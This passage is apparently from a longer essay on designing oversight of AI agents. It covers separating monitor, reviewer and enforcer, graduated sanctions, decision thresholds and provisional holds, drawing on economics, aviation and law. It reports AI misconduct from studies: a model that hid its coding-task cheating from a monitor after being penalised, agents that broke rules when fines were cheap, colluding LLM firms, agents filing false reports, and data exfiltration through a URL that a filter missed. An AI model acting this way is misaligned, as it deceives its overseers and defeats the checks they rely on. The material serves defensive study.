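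His example is a worker who makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer who inspects a sample. If every payment is in the open, the owner can simply pay the engineer a fixed wage whatever he reports, so he has no reason to lie. She can then base the worker's pay on the report.

If the worker and the engineer can secretly pay each other, they both gain when the engineer reports fewer faults and they split the money the worker saves, because a bad report costs the worker money and the engineer nothing. In the extreme case where the owner can observe only that the parts arrived, no reward scheme can get any information from the engineer, and she might as well not employ him. If she can observe some outcome that varies with quality, she can tie the engineer's pay to it and recover part of her loss from their collusion.

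The transfers need not be cash. Tirole draws on Michel Crozier's studies of a Paris accounting office and the French tobacco monopoly, where foremen usually took their employees' side and higher managers found it very hard to learn what went on in the workshops. He expects organisations to respond by keeping relationships short, using outside consultants and mobile inspectors, and setting impersonal rules that leave the middle level little discretion.

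Another response is to divide the supervisor's job. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, show that splitting tasks and information among several regulators can make collusion cheaper to prevent, without assuming that any of them is honest. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, explain that separation leaves each regulator unsure what the others know, which undermines the side deals they can make with the firm.

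In a simplified example with invented numbers, a firm has committed two violations, one visible in its payment records and the other in its network logs. It keeps a profit of 100 if neither is reported, 30 if one is, and nothing if both are. An overseer who sees both sets of records can demand up to 100 for silence. To keep that overseer honest, the public has to offer a reward of 100 for a full report.

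Suppose instead that one overseer sees only the payments and another only the network, and the first doesn't know what the second has found. If the second has found nothing, the first overseer's silence saves the firm 70, the difference between 100 and 30. If the second is going to report, the first overseer's silence saves only 30. A cautious overseer asks for a bribe of 30, which the firm will accept either way. A reward of 30 for each overseer is then enough to match the bribe.

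| Arrangement | Bribe an overseer can ask | Total reward needed for honesty |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer sees both violations | 100 | 100 |
| Two overseers, each asking a price the firm would accept in any case | 30 each | 60 |
| Two overseers, each gambling on the higher price | 70 each | 140 |
| Two overseers who conspire | 100 together | 100 |

The third row shows why Laffont and Martimort's result requires the regulators' offers to be "safe", meaning that the agent accepts them whatever his characteristics. An overseer who asks for 70 and is refused can still report the violation and collect the reward, so asking risks nothing and only a reward of 70 removes the temptation. Separation then costs more than a single overseer. The result also depends on who makes the offer. If the firm does, it can give each overseer 31, which is more than the reward of 30, and keep 38 for itself.

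Hiriart and colleagues also favor separation, using a model of a firm that risks causing an accident. One monitor inspects the firm before any accident and another investigates afterwards. If a single body does both jobs, the firm can spread its bribes over many occasions, which makes them easier to hide. If the monitors are separate, the second may uncover both the negligence and the earlier bribe. The model assumes that the monitors do not collude directly with each other. The paper also finds that separating honest monitors makes no difference, so separation helps only when monitors might be captured.

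Separation may be hard to achieve even where it is worthwhile. Laffont and Meleu (2001), in *Separation of powers and development*, argue that separation of powers is more valuable in developing countries and, for the same reasons, more expensive to put in place.

A bigger gap between these models and the separation of diagnosis, adjudication and enforcement is that the two overseers in the example can each report independently, so the firm has to silence both. In the company with the copied table, the monitor, the reviewer and the administrator form a chain, so corrupting any one of them is enough to bury a violation. Suppose each of the three is corrupt with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. The chain then buries a real violation about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for a single overseer who does all three jobs. But the chain protects an innocent party much better. A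 malicious penalty needs all three to be corrupt, which happens roughly once in 8,000 cases instead of once in 20, provided that an honest reviewer would see through a fabricated finding.

Separating the functions mainly protects the accused, while Laffont and Martimort's result supports having separate sources of evidence with separate routes to the judge. Where cover-ups are a concern, the design needs both. For example, a database host could be able to send its log to the reviewer without going through the monitor's owners.

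The people who control a monitor can have reasons to make it lenient, even though the software itself does not take bribes. A product team that can raise the monitor's threshold before a launch is in the position of Tirole's engineer, except that no one needs to pay it secretly because its bonus already depends on the launch. Capture is hardest to notice when the supervisor monitors less. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to a supervisor who is paid to stop monitoring rather than to falsify his findings. The equivalent for an AI monitor is a tool whose use is not logged, which leaves no false report for an auditor to find.

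### Investigators who cannot punish

Aviation investigators learn more when they have no power to punish. This is a reason to separate investigation from punishment that has little to do with protecting the accused.

For many years Canada's Department of Transport set safety standards, licensed airlines and crews, ran airports and air traffic control, enforced its rules and also investigated crashes. An investigator who traced a crash to air traffic control would have been blaming their own employer. Hiriart and colleagues recount that worries about the regulator's independence from the industry grew until the government created a separate Canadian Aviation Safety Board to investigate accidents.

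Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation makes prevention the sole objective of an accident investigation and excludes apportioning blame or liability. Courts and regulators may still punish people, but in separate proceedings. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes. It cannot rewrite the rules or fine an airline, and federal law keeps its accident reports out of civil suits for damages. The separation is not complete, because the Board also hears appeals from pilots whose licences the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has suspended, but it assigns those appeals to administrative law judges rather than its crash investigators.

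Separating diagnosis from enforcement can delay action on known problems. After two trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, the NTSB called for automatic controls that would stop a train when its crew failed to. The NTSB could not require these controls, only repeat its recommendation. Congress made them compulsory on major lines in 2008, and the railways finished installing them at the end of 2020, half a century after the collision.

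NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System goes further and separates the *collection* of evidence from enforcement. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia. Six weeks earlier a United crew had narrowly survived the same misunderstanding, but the warning had not spread beyond United. The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend them. NASA, which does not regulate pilots, took over the reports the next year, and its staff remove the names. The FAA does not use the reports for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes, and it normally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Pilots, controllers and mechanics have since sent in more than two million reports. Because people choose whether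 to write, the reports show what can go wrong but are weak evidence of how often it does.

These systems deal with accidents and with people who can withhold what they know. Engineers at an AI developer can do the same, so a confidential channel to someone without disciplinary power should help for much the same reason. However, the company can read an agent's logs without promising the agent anything.

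But something close to the pilots' reluctance does appear in models when developers use a monitor's findings to penalise them during training. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker described a model that cheated on coding tasks and often wrote down its plan in its reasoning. When they penalised it for plans that a monitor could spot, it stopped writing them down but still cheated much of the time. This need not involve fear, because training favoured any behaviour that escaped the penalty, including concealed cheating. A developer that wants a monitor to keep detecting misconduct therefore has to be careful about basing penalties directly on its findings, at least where the penalty changes the model. Revoking a credential does not have this effect unless the episode later becomes training data.

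### The case for a single overseer

Separation also has drawbacks. The person who understands a flagged biology protocol well enough to find it suspicious is often the person best placed to say whether it broke a rule, and a reviewer who has to learn the field first will be slow and may be wrong. Three holders also cost more than one. For an agent that only fixes date formats, paying for three people or three models would probably cost more than any harm the agent could do. Some actions take effect before a second holder can read the file. Three holders are also harder to hold responsible than one, because each can blame the others, much as the two designated overseers in the hiring system risked leaving the work to each other.

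Some economic research also supports this. Hiriart and colleagues cite Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny's 1993 argument that several officials with power over one firm may each demand a bribe and together extract more than a single official would. Honest officials can similarly cause longer delays when each asks for another form.

American administrative law has weighed these drawbacks for decades and settled on a compromise. In formal hearings, Section 554(d) of the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs federal agencies, bars an employee who investigates or prosecutes a case from deciding that case or a factually related one. The employee also may not advise on the decision, except as a witness or counsel in public proceedings. Investigators may not supervise the official who presides. The agency as a whole can still investigate, prosecute and decide, and the section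 exempts its heads, which is why the Federal Trade Commission's members can both issue a complaint and rule on it. The section also exempts applications for initial licences and disputes over utility rates, which usually don't involve accusing anyone.

The Constitution requires less separation than the statute. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a Wisconsin medical board had investigated a doctor and planned to hold its own hearing on whether to suspend his licence. A lower court stopped the hearing. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed and held that combining investigation and adjudication does not by itself deny due process. Courts presume that adjudicators are honest, so a challenger has to show that, on a realistic view of human psychology, the particular combination carries too great a risk of bias. The Court compared the board to a judge who signs an arrest warrant and later presides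 at the trial.

The presumption has limits. As a district attorney, Ronald Castille authorised his office to seek the death penalty against Terrance Williams. Nearly thirty years later, as chief justice of Pennsylvania, he joined a decision that reinstated the sentence. In *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), the Supreme Court held that he should have stood aside, because nobody may be both accuser and judge in the same case. *Williams* differs from *Withrow* in how personal the judge's earlier involvement was.

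An AI developer could adopt the rule in section 554(d) without creating a new organisation, because the rule separates people within an existing one. The team that builds and tunes the monitor would not rule on its alarms or supervise or advise those who do, but it could give evidence that everyone can see. The presumption of honesty is harder to adopt, because courts extend it to officials who have sworn an oath, give reasons and face judicial review. None of this is true of a classifier with a threshold, so its developers would have to justify the presumption with measured error rates.

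### Must the judge sit outside the system?

Sawaf (2026) argues in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* that separating these roles within a company is not enough, because governing a system, by definition, requires judgement from structurally outside it. On this view, a football team that officiates its own match isn't refereeing at all.

His more technical argument is that a model checking its own output against its own principles cannot verify that the check is sound, since whatever shifts the model's behaviour may also shift the check. He makes exceptions for an evaluator that is trivially independent of what it evaluates, like a thermostat measuring a room, and for one whose failures are independent of the system's. He answers the objection that internal monitors may be extremely capable by saying that capability does not give them legitimacy, since even a brilliant audit by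 someone on the firm's payroll cannot give outsiders independent verification.

Sawaf also argues that oversight can have both access and independence. Regulators outside the company usually see too little, and monitors inside it answer to the company. He proposes an outside layer between the system and its users, through which every prompt and action would pass. The layer would be accountable to a body other than the operator, contain rules written by public authorities, and keep its decisions open to inspection.

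Sawaf's argument is entirely theoretical. He presents no data and leaves the technical design to a later paper. He does not settle who should run the layer, who should give it authority or how countries would coordinate. He also excludes models that run locally or in isolated environments, which is hard to reconcile with his own test that a framework fails unless it covers the whole range of threats.

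Moving the judge outside also doesn't guarantee the independent failures he asks for. Kohli found that models from different developers share many of their errors, so an external layer could be under a different authority and still miss the same cases as the system it monitors.

His historical claim is also too broad. He writes that every serious institutional tradition of the last three centuries has refused to let an entity govern itself, and he cites the licensing of physicians by external bodies. The board that investigated Dr Larkin, however, consisted of practising physicians. It was external to him but not to his profession, and the Supreme Court let it both investigate and judge.

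The most important gap in the division of functions is that the layer would diagnose, adjudicate and enforce in one pass, since it would read each action, judge it and decide whether to let it through. Sawaf separates the overseer from the overseen, which the company's internal wall cannot do, but gives the overseer all three powers. An outside layer with a poor threshold could block thousands of harmless actions a day, just as an inside one could, and the users whose work it stopped would need somebody outside the layer to hear their complaints.

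## How should the response rise with the evidence and the harm?

A company can respond to a suspected violation by blocking the action, but it can also keep fuller logs, warn someone, slow the agent down, take away one permission or shut the agent off for good. Most of these alternatives do less damage than blocking if the suspicion is mistaken. Michigan's program went from an unanswered questionnaire to a heavy penalty with almost none of these steps in between. A graduated response orders the options by severity and requires stronger evidence, or repeated violations, for the harsher ones.

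### Village commons and the regulator's pyramid

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied commons, which are resources such as pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals that many people share and anyone can overuse. She compared communities that had managed one for generations with others that had failed, and drew eight design principles from the successful ones. One principle is graduated sanctions, meaning that other users, or officials accountable to the users, penalise rule-breakers according to the seriousness and context of the offence.

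In Japanese villages that Ostrom describes, a guard who caught someone gathering out of season might demand a little cash or sake on the spot. The village could also confiscate the harvest, the tools and the horse, and as a last resort it could ostracise or banish the offender. Ostrom explains that penalties start small because most users keep the rules as long as they believe others do. A light penalty is enough to show the offender that somebody noticed and to reassure everyone else that cheats get caught, whereas a cooperative neighbour who broke a rule in a bad year may come to resent a heavy one.

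Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 studies in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* and found Ostrom's principles well supported overall. But the evidence consists mostly of case studies, and communities that last tend to follow several of the principles at once, so it is hard to say how much the graduated sanctions contributed. Villagers also expect to live beside each other for decades. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) is therefore right to claim only that Ostrom's finding may also hold for AI agents.

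Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite developed a similar idea for government inspectors in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They draw the regulator's options as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the licence and, at the tip, permanent loss of the licence. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up when a firm refuses to cooperate and moves back down when the firm cooperates. Most cases should end near the base, partly because a manager who knows that the inspector could close the plant has good reason to listen to advice.

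Evidence for the pyramid is patchier than its influence on regulators would suggest. In a study of Australian nursing homes, Makkai and Braithwaite (1994) found that compliance improved where inspectors made their disapproval clear but treated managers with respect, and fell where inspectors stigmatised them. This finding supports the pyramid's lower levels but doesn't test escalation. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement*, looked for the full pattern in how Australia's competition regulator treated large businesses and found little sign of it. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, object that escalating one step at a time makes little sense where a single failure could be catastrophic, or where the regulator meets a firm too rarely to have anything like a conversation with it.

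Their objection applies with some force to AI agents, which can take thousands of actions before anyone has written a warning. A ladder for agents therefore needs a way to decide which step to start on.

### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a probability $p$ that an agent has committed a violation, and is considering one particular response. If she acts and there was no violation, the mistake costs $C_{\text{wrong}}$. If she does nothing and there was one, that mistake costs $C_{\text{miss}}$. Acting has the lower expected cost when $(1-p) \times C_{\text{wrong}}$ is smaller than $p \times C_{\text{miss}}$, which rearranges to

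$$p > \frac{C_{\text{wrong}}}{C_{\text{wrong}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so they can be in any unit. The table uses invented costs to apply the rule to the coding agent that copied 40,000 customer records.

| Response | Cost of acting wrongly | Cost of wrongly not acting | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra logging | 1 (some storage) | 99 (no evidence if the file leaves the machine) | 1% |
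| Hold on database access | 20 (an engineer waits for the invoice fix) | 80 (the agent can send the records out) | 20% |
| Permanent revocation | 900 (the company rebuilds every job that relied on the agent's access) | 100 (the agent may copy the table again after the hold ends) | 90% |

The monitor's 85% estimate easily justifies the logging and the hold, but not permanent revocation. At 85%, revoking access has an expected loss of 0.15 × 900, or 135, while leaving it in place has an expected loss of 0.85 × 100, or 85.

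The rule also shows how much more evidence each step needs. In the earlier example of a million actions a day, only 0.19% of the local monitor's alarms were true, too few to justify even the extra logging. Of the alarms that the domain model confirmed, 7.9% were true, enough for logging but not for a hold. To reach 20%, the reviewer needs one more piece of evidence that is about three times as likely to appear when there is a violation as when there isn't. To reach 90%, she needs evidence that is about a hundred times as likely. A log entry showing a large upload to an unknown address might be that strong, but a third model's agreement probably isn't.

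Greater potential harm lowers the threshold for acting. If the table held medical records and the harm from wrongly leaving the access in place rose from 80 to 1,980, the reviewer should impose the hold at a probability of 1% instead of 20%. This answers Baldwin and Black's objection, because a first suspicion can justify a severe step when the possible harm is large enough. Reversible responses are useful for a related reason, since a temporary stop before judgement does little harm if it is mistaken and so needs only weak evidence.

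The rule requires calibrated probabilities, so a monitor's score of 0.85 can be used as a probability only if about 85% of the cases with that score turn out to be violations. The rule also accounts for uncertainty about whether a breach occurred, but not for how severe a penalty the breach deserves. At 99% certainty, it would favour permanent revocation over doing nothing, even for a first breach that a thirty-day restriction would have corrected with far less harm. A reviewer therefore has to compare each response with milder ones as well as with inaction, and an organisation may want to cap the penalty for a small breach however strong the evidence is.

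### When does a sanction deter?

The threshold rule deals with a violation that may already have happened. Deterrence concerns the next one, and depends on what the violator expects. If $p$ is now the probability that a violation leads to a sanction, $S$ is the loss the sanction causes and $G$ is the gain from violating, a violator who cares only about payoffs will comply when

$$p \times S \ge G$$

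If an agent can gain 100 by breaking a rule and has a 25% chance of being penalised, the sanction must be at least 400. In their framework paper, Pierucci and colleagues prove the simpler case in which every violation is sanctioned, so the sanction only has to exceed the largest gain available to any agent.

The condition assumes that compliant agents never suffer the sanction. If they suffer it with probability $q$, compliance is worth less, and the requirement becomes $(p - q) \times S \ge G$. With a 5% rate of false penalties, the sanction in the example has to rise from 400 to 500. At 25%, no sanction would deter the agent, because it would be equally likely to suffer the sanction whether or not it complied.

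The economist Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime implies that a large penalty can substitute for frequent detection, which would suit a company with few reviewers. The threshold rule limits this substitution. Harsher penalties do more damage when wrongly imposed, so they require stronger proof, and fewer violations will meet the standard. If doubling the penalty from 400 to 800 cuts the share of violations penalized from 25% to 10%, the expected penalty drops from 100 to 80 and the agent gains by violating.

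*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested whether AI agents respond to penalties in this way, using twelve models as purchasing assistants. A regulation required any purchase above $1,000 to come from a supplier with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the prompt stated the rule as a command without mentioning a penalty, Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier every time. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell to 34%. With a likely audit and a fine of $7,200, it returned to 100%.

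The deterrence condition explains the violations, since the expected cost of an unlikely $2,400 fine is less than a certain saving of $2,400. It does not obviously explain why the model complied when nobody had mentioned a fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with Gneezy and Rustichini's study of Israeli daycare centres, where more parents came late after the centres introduced a fine for lateness, apparently because the parents treated the fine as a price. A simpler explanation is that a model that reads nothing about penalties may assume a serious one, and so learns from the small fine that enforcement is weak. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

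The effect also varies widely between models. Five of the twelve still complied 100% of the time when the prompt added the small fine to the command. When the prompt described the regulation neutrally instead of commanding compliance, mentioning the same fine reduced compliance in half of the models, and Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 60% to 8%. Telling Grok that another company had been fined then raised its compliance to 92%, although the stated penalty was unchanged. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, so differences of a few points mean little. The fines were also only described in prompts, and no agent paid one.

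### A market with warnings, fines and suspensions

In January 2026 Pierucci and colleagues published an experiment in which the sanctions did reduce the agents' payoffs. It used a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Language models ran two firms that could each make the same two products. The models could not message each other, but they saw the market's recent history and kept notes between rounds. They could still collude if each firm specialised in one product and left the other to its rival.

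The market ran under three conditions. In the first, the firms' only rule was to maximise profit. In the second, their prompts contained a ban on colluding or dividing the market. In the third, an "institution" with three components monitored the market and imposed sanctions.

The Oracle, an ordinary program with fixed thresholds, checked for four signs of collusion: firms changing output in the same direction at the same time, output levels that stayed unusually close, a product dominated by one firm, and a firm concentrating on one product. When the signs crossed the thresholds, it opened a case. A policy program, declared in the public manifest before the first round, then selected a response based on the case and the firm's current status. The Controller could apply that response only if the manifest listed it, the firm's status allowed it and any waiting period had passed. It recorded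 each decision in a log that nobody could rewrite.

The first response was a warning, which cost nothing. Fines came next, at 35%, 75% and then 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. The last step was suspension, which forced the firm's output to zero for several rounds. Warnings and suspensions expired, and two consecutive rounds of improved behaviour earned a credit that a firm could use to reduce its fine by one level. Each round, both firms received a notice with their status, the penalties in force and how to recover.

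Three models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) were each paired with a copy of themselves and with the other two, which made six configurations and 90 runs per condition. Pierucci and colleagues graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion).

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

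The institution reduced the mean tier in all six configurations. The written prohibition had very little effect on average, and GPT-5 Mini playing against itself colluded more under the prohibition (3.60) than without it (2.93). The framework paper offers an explanation based on Crawford and Ostrom's grammar of rules, in which a norm becomes a rule only when it includes an "or else". The prohibition warned of "regulatory scrutiny" but attached no consequence to a breach.

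Over the 90 runs, the institution issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and only nine runs passed without any enforcement. The firms kept crossing the thresholds and paid almost five fines per run on average, so the threat of enforcement does not seem to have been enough to stop them, but they colluded less than they otherwise would have. The institution imposed only 12 suspensions and denied 244 requests for one because the signs of coordination had not persisted for long enough. Suspension, the strictest step, thus had its own, higher standard of evidence, as the threshold rule would suggest.

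The experiment did not compare separated functions with merged ones, so the 244 denials do not show that a separate judge restrained a prosecutor. The denials followed from a fixed condition rather than a new review of the evidence, and a single program with the same thresholds and ladder might have produced identical results.

Other features of the experiment make the size of the effect hard to interpret. The Oracle's thresholds and the collusion tiers both relied on market concentration and specialisation, so a firm that learned to satisfy the Oracle would also score well in the results. The notices advised firms to diversify across products and tracked their progress, so some of the improvement may have come from clearer, more frequent instructions rather than the fines. The experiment also had only two firms and fixed thresholds, so it can't show what would happen among dozens of firms,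 or after firms had time to find ways around the thresholds. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge the narrow market and the risk that firms will game fixed thresholds.

The experiments also never varied the ladder of sanctions. Their framework paper compares three designs without testing them. With two states, active and suspended, the designer has about three settings to choose, but a trivial pricing anomaly has the same consequence as a cartel. Adding a warning raises the number of settings to about nine, and adding fines and separate routes back to active status raises it to eighteen or more. Each extra step allows a finer response but gives the designer more to get wrong. No experiment yet shows where the best balance lies.

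### Escalating penalties for false accusations

Graduated responses can also apply to accusers. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulated markets and a fishery in which agents could report each other for breaking rules. When any report led to immediate removal, misbehaving agents filed false reports against competitors. In two of the three environments, agents fine-tuned on unrelated bad advice and insecure code got well-behaved agents removed almost as fast as misbehaving ones.

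The researchers then had a small model check reports, and tried two penalties for agents whose reports it rejected. One removed the agent after a single rejected report. The other gave each agent a reputation, which determined how much weight its reports carried, and counted each further false report more heavily than the last. An agent starts with a reputation of 2/3, enough for one report to trigger a check. If the first false report counts three times as much as a valid one and the second six times as much, the agent's reputation falls to 1/3, too low for one report to trigger a check, and then to 1/6.

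The escalating version ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and adversary. Removing reporters immediately was less dependable, and in one setting it did worse than chance because honest agents sometimes file mistaken reports. However, immediate removal was the best method in five of the six settings where the bad agents' prompts hinted at abusing the reports or openly told them to. Graduated penalties seem worthwhile when errors come from a mix of careless and malicious people or agents. If a designer knows that nearly every false report is deliberate, leniency towards a first false report mostly helps the attacker.

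These results concern only penalties for reporters. An agent that broke the underlying rules still faced just one sanction, removal, so Ye and Steinhardt did not test graduated penalties for violators.

### Whom does the sanction reach?

Ostrom's villagers remembered their fines and had to pay them, but AI agents may not remember a penalty or have to pay it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for agents, argues that agents can respond to a legal incentive if it affects their goals and they learn of it while operating. The firms in the Cournot market met both conditions, since they were trying to maximise profit and read about their penalties every round.

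If the access administrator takes away a permission on Monday from a coding agent that starts each task with an empty memory, the copy that starts work on Tuesday won't know this and will have no reason to behave differently. In *Deliberative Curation*, a proposed protocol for knowledge bases that agents write together, Johnson (2026) concludes that escalating sanctions can deter attentive operators and agents with memory, but can only contain everyone else, by limiting how fast an agent acts or what it can reach. A warning does not restrict an agent that forgets it, so sanctions for such agents should begin with a technical restriction or a message to somebody who will remember.

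Software around the agent can supply some of the missing memory, as the notices in the Cournot market did by placing each firm's record in its prompt. But the agent still needs a goal that the penalty affects, and losing a table would not matter to an agent whose only goal is to fix date formats. Pierucci and colleagues also suggest using the record of sanctions to train the models themselves. That would change the agent more lastingly, but it could also teach the agent to hide its misconduct, as happened in OpenAI's coding experiment.

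Johnson also separates broken agents from hostile ones by the pattern of their errors, since random errors suggest a fault and systematic ones suggest intent. An agent that submits duplicates or votes at random because of a software bug goes into quarantine, where its work counts for less but it does not move up the ladder. If the operator doesn't repair it in time, the ordinary sanctions apply. The distinction is sensible but untested, because no agent in Johnson's simulation triggered the sanctions.

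Escalating sanctions for repeated violations also depends on the agent keeping the same identity. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* points out that a sanctioned agent might clone itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of an indebted company can close it and open another. Its next violation would then be treated as its first. One remedy is to require a deposit for each new identity, so that creating one puts money at risk. Another is to attach the record of violations to someone who can't be copied. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a registry that ties every agent to one or more identified legal persons.

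The person or company behind the agent is often the right target. In the purchasing experiment, a board policy that put cost first reduced compliance to between 0% and 4% in five models, whatever the size of the fine. Restricting those agents would contain the damage, but the next agent to read the same policy would probably make the same purchases. Only a sanction that reaches the board, such as a legal fine, gives anyone a reason to change the policy. The company with the copied table has a similar, smaller problem. The agent could copy the records because somebody had left it with an old credential, and taking the table away would not make that person more careful.

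### The way back down

A violator that can't recover its standing has little reason to improve. If a firm in the Cournot market had paid 100% of its profits in every later round, it would have earned nothing whether it competed or colluded. It could have gained only by avoiding detection.

The same reasoning applies before anyone has been caught. Suppose an engineering team discovers that its agent copied the customer table, and estimates a 40% chance that somebody else will find out. If every discovered breach leads to permanent revocation, a loss of 900 for the team, then reporting means losing 900 and keeping quiet means an expected loss of 360, so the team does better by deleting the file and saying nothing. If a prompt report leads instead to a thirty-day restriction, a loss of 30, while discovered concealment still leads to revocation, the team does better by reporting. The milder response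 therefore produces more evidence, for roughly the same reason that pilots report their mistakes to NASA.

Pierucci and colleagues built restoration into their ladder to make a return to competition worthwhile and to avoid rewarding concealment. The firms earned 30 credits and used 24 of them. But no condition left restoration out, so the experiment can't show how much it contributed.

Restoring a firm's standing too easily creates a different loophole. A firm that regains full standing after two good rounds can collude, take the penalty, behave for two rounds and start again. Ye and Steinhardt found a version of this in their simpler reputation system, where an agent could offset false reports with valid ones indefinitely. Raising the penalty for each further offence closed the loophole because the system kept counting old offences.

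An agent can therefore regain access before the record of its violation expires. In the example of the copied table, the agent regains access to the table after thirty days, but the reviewer's finding might stay on file for a year. If the agent copies the table again on day forty, the reviewer treats it as a second violation, and she will probably first ask why nobody changed how the company issues credentials.

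## How can oversight stop an action in time without prejudging the case?

A thirty-day restriction comes too late if the coding agent has already sent the customer table to an outside address. Later review can correct a wrong date on an invoice, but it can't unsend an email. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that any standard for human oversight must address the gap that opens when agents carry out many steps without a person approving each one.

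Warnings are little help if nobody acts on them. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, made more than four million unintended trades in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but the firm had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

### "Observation is not governance"

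In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026) makes a general argument against relying on monitoring. A monitor that only observes can detect a violation after it happens but cannot prevent it. If it also has the authority and the means to block the action, McCann considers it a "governance boundary" rather than a monitor.

McCann also argues that small gaps in coverage add up. If a monitor covers 99% of the ways an agent can act, the probability that at least one of $n$ independent actions escapes it is

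$$1 - 0.99^n$$

This is 63% after 100 actions and 99.996% after 1,000. In one of his examples, a filter checks an agent's outgoing emails for sensitive data, but the agent puts the data into a web address and opens it with its browser, which the filter doesn't cover.

These percentages are the chance that an action goes unobserved, and most unobserved actions are harmless. In the earlier example, ten of a million daily actions were harmful. With a 1% gap, one harmful action would go unobserved every ten days if harmful actions were no more likely than others to fall into the gap. An attacker who looks for the gap will find it much more often. The formula therefore probably exaggerates the danger from accidents and understates the danger from attacks.

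McCann proposes taking away the agent's ability to act directly. The agent's code can only submit a structured request, and a single gate either performs the requested action or refuses it, much as an operating system writes files on a program's behalf. The checks do not seem to slow actions down. In a small test of 50 runs, actions took a median of 0.23 milliseconds with the checks and 0.24 without them. But McCann, who works at Mashin, acknowledges that most existing agent frameworks would need rebuilding, and that the gate would enforce a bad policy just as it would a good one.

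The gate alone would not have stopped the coding agent from copying the customer table. It checks whether a request carries the required permission, and the agent still had a valid database credential. Whether the task needed 40,000 real records is a question about purpose, so a monitor has to estimate the answer and a person then has to judge. McCann is right that oversight has to control some point that actions must pass through, but that doesn't mean whoever controls that point should also decide whether the agent broke a rule.

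### How a provisional hold works

A provisional hold gives the monitor, or a gate acting on its findings, a small and temporary enforcement power. This concedes part of McCann's argument, since the monitor can now cause a stop. But the monitor still cannot rule that a violation occurred or keep the stop in place.

American courts have a similar device for emergencies. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The judge decides only that the harm would happen before a hearing could be held, and leaves open who is right. The order expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to an extension.

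A written rule should set out in advance what can trigger a hold on an AI agent. A sensible rule would require both a high enough probability of a violation and a next step that is hard to undo. An agent that may be using the wrong date format doesn't need a hold, because someone can correct the dates later.

The hold should stop as little as possible while keeping the harm from becoming permanent. Copying the table into a working folder is reversible, because someone can delete the copy, but sending the copy out is not. The gate can therefore block the agent from making outgoing connections or reading more of the table, and leave everything else running. The agent can continue the invoice fix using a dozen made-up rows.

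Stopping can also do damage. If an agent is stopped while moving records between two databases, it may have deleted them from the first but not yet written them to the second. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act, which requires that the overseer of a high-risk system be able to halt it "in a safe state". The gate should therefore let the agent finish or reverse the current transfer. *The Law of Stop* also argues that the safest design is sometimes a machine that stops itself before summoning a person, the same order as in a provisional hold.

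Under the threshold rule, a hold needs a time limit because a longer hold requires a higher probability. In the earlier table, a mistaken hold carried a loss of 20 and a mistaken failure to impose one carried a loss of 80, so the hold required a probability of 20%. Suppose the 20 represents four hours of waiting, at a loss of 5 an hour. A mistaken hold of a full day then carries a loss of 120, which raises the required probability to 60%. After about ninety hours, even the monitor's estimate of 85% is too low to justify the hold unless somebody finds more evidence.

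Someone other than the monitor or the team that tunes it must confirm the hold before the time limit runs out. That reviewer should decide only whether there is still good reason to keep the action on hold while the inquiry continues. She can therefore confirm a hold and later clear the agent without contradicting herself. She may still find it harder to clear the agent after confirming the hold, so a company with enough staff could have one reviewer confirm holds and another decide the cases.

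### The customer table, with a clock

With a four-hour limit on unconfirmed holds, the case of the copied table might go as follows.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, 14:02:07 | The agent copies the customer table into its working folder. |
| 14:02:08 | The monitor estimates an 85% probability that the task did not need the table. The gate blocks outgoing connections and further reading of the table, starts the four-hour clock and alerts the reviewer on duty. |
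| 14:02:09 | The agent receives a message that the table is unavailable and continues the invoice fix with made-up rows. |
| 14:18 | The reviewer finishes the cases ahead of this one and opens the file. |
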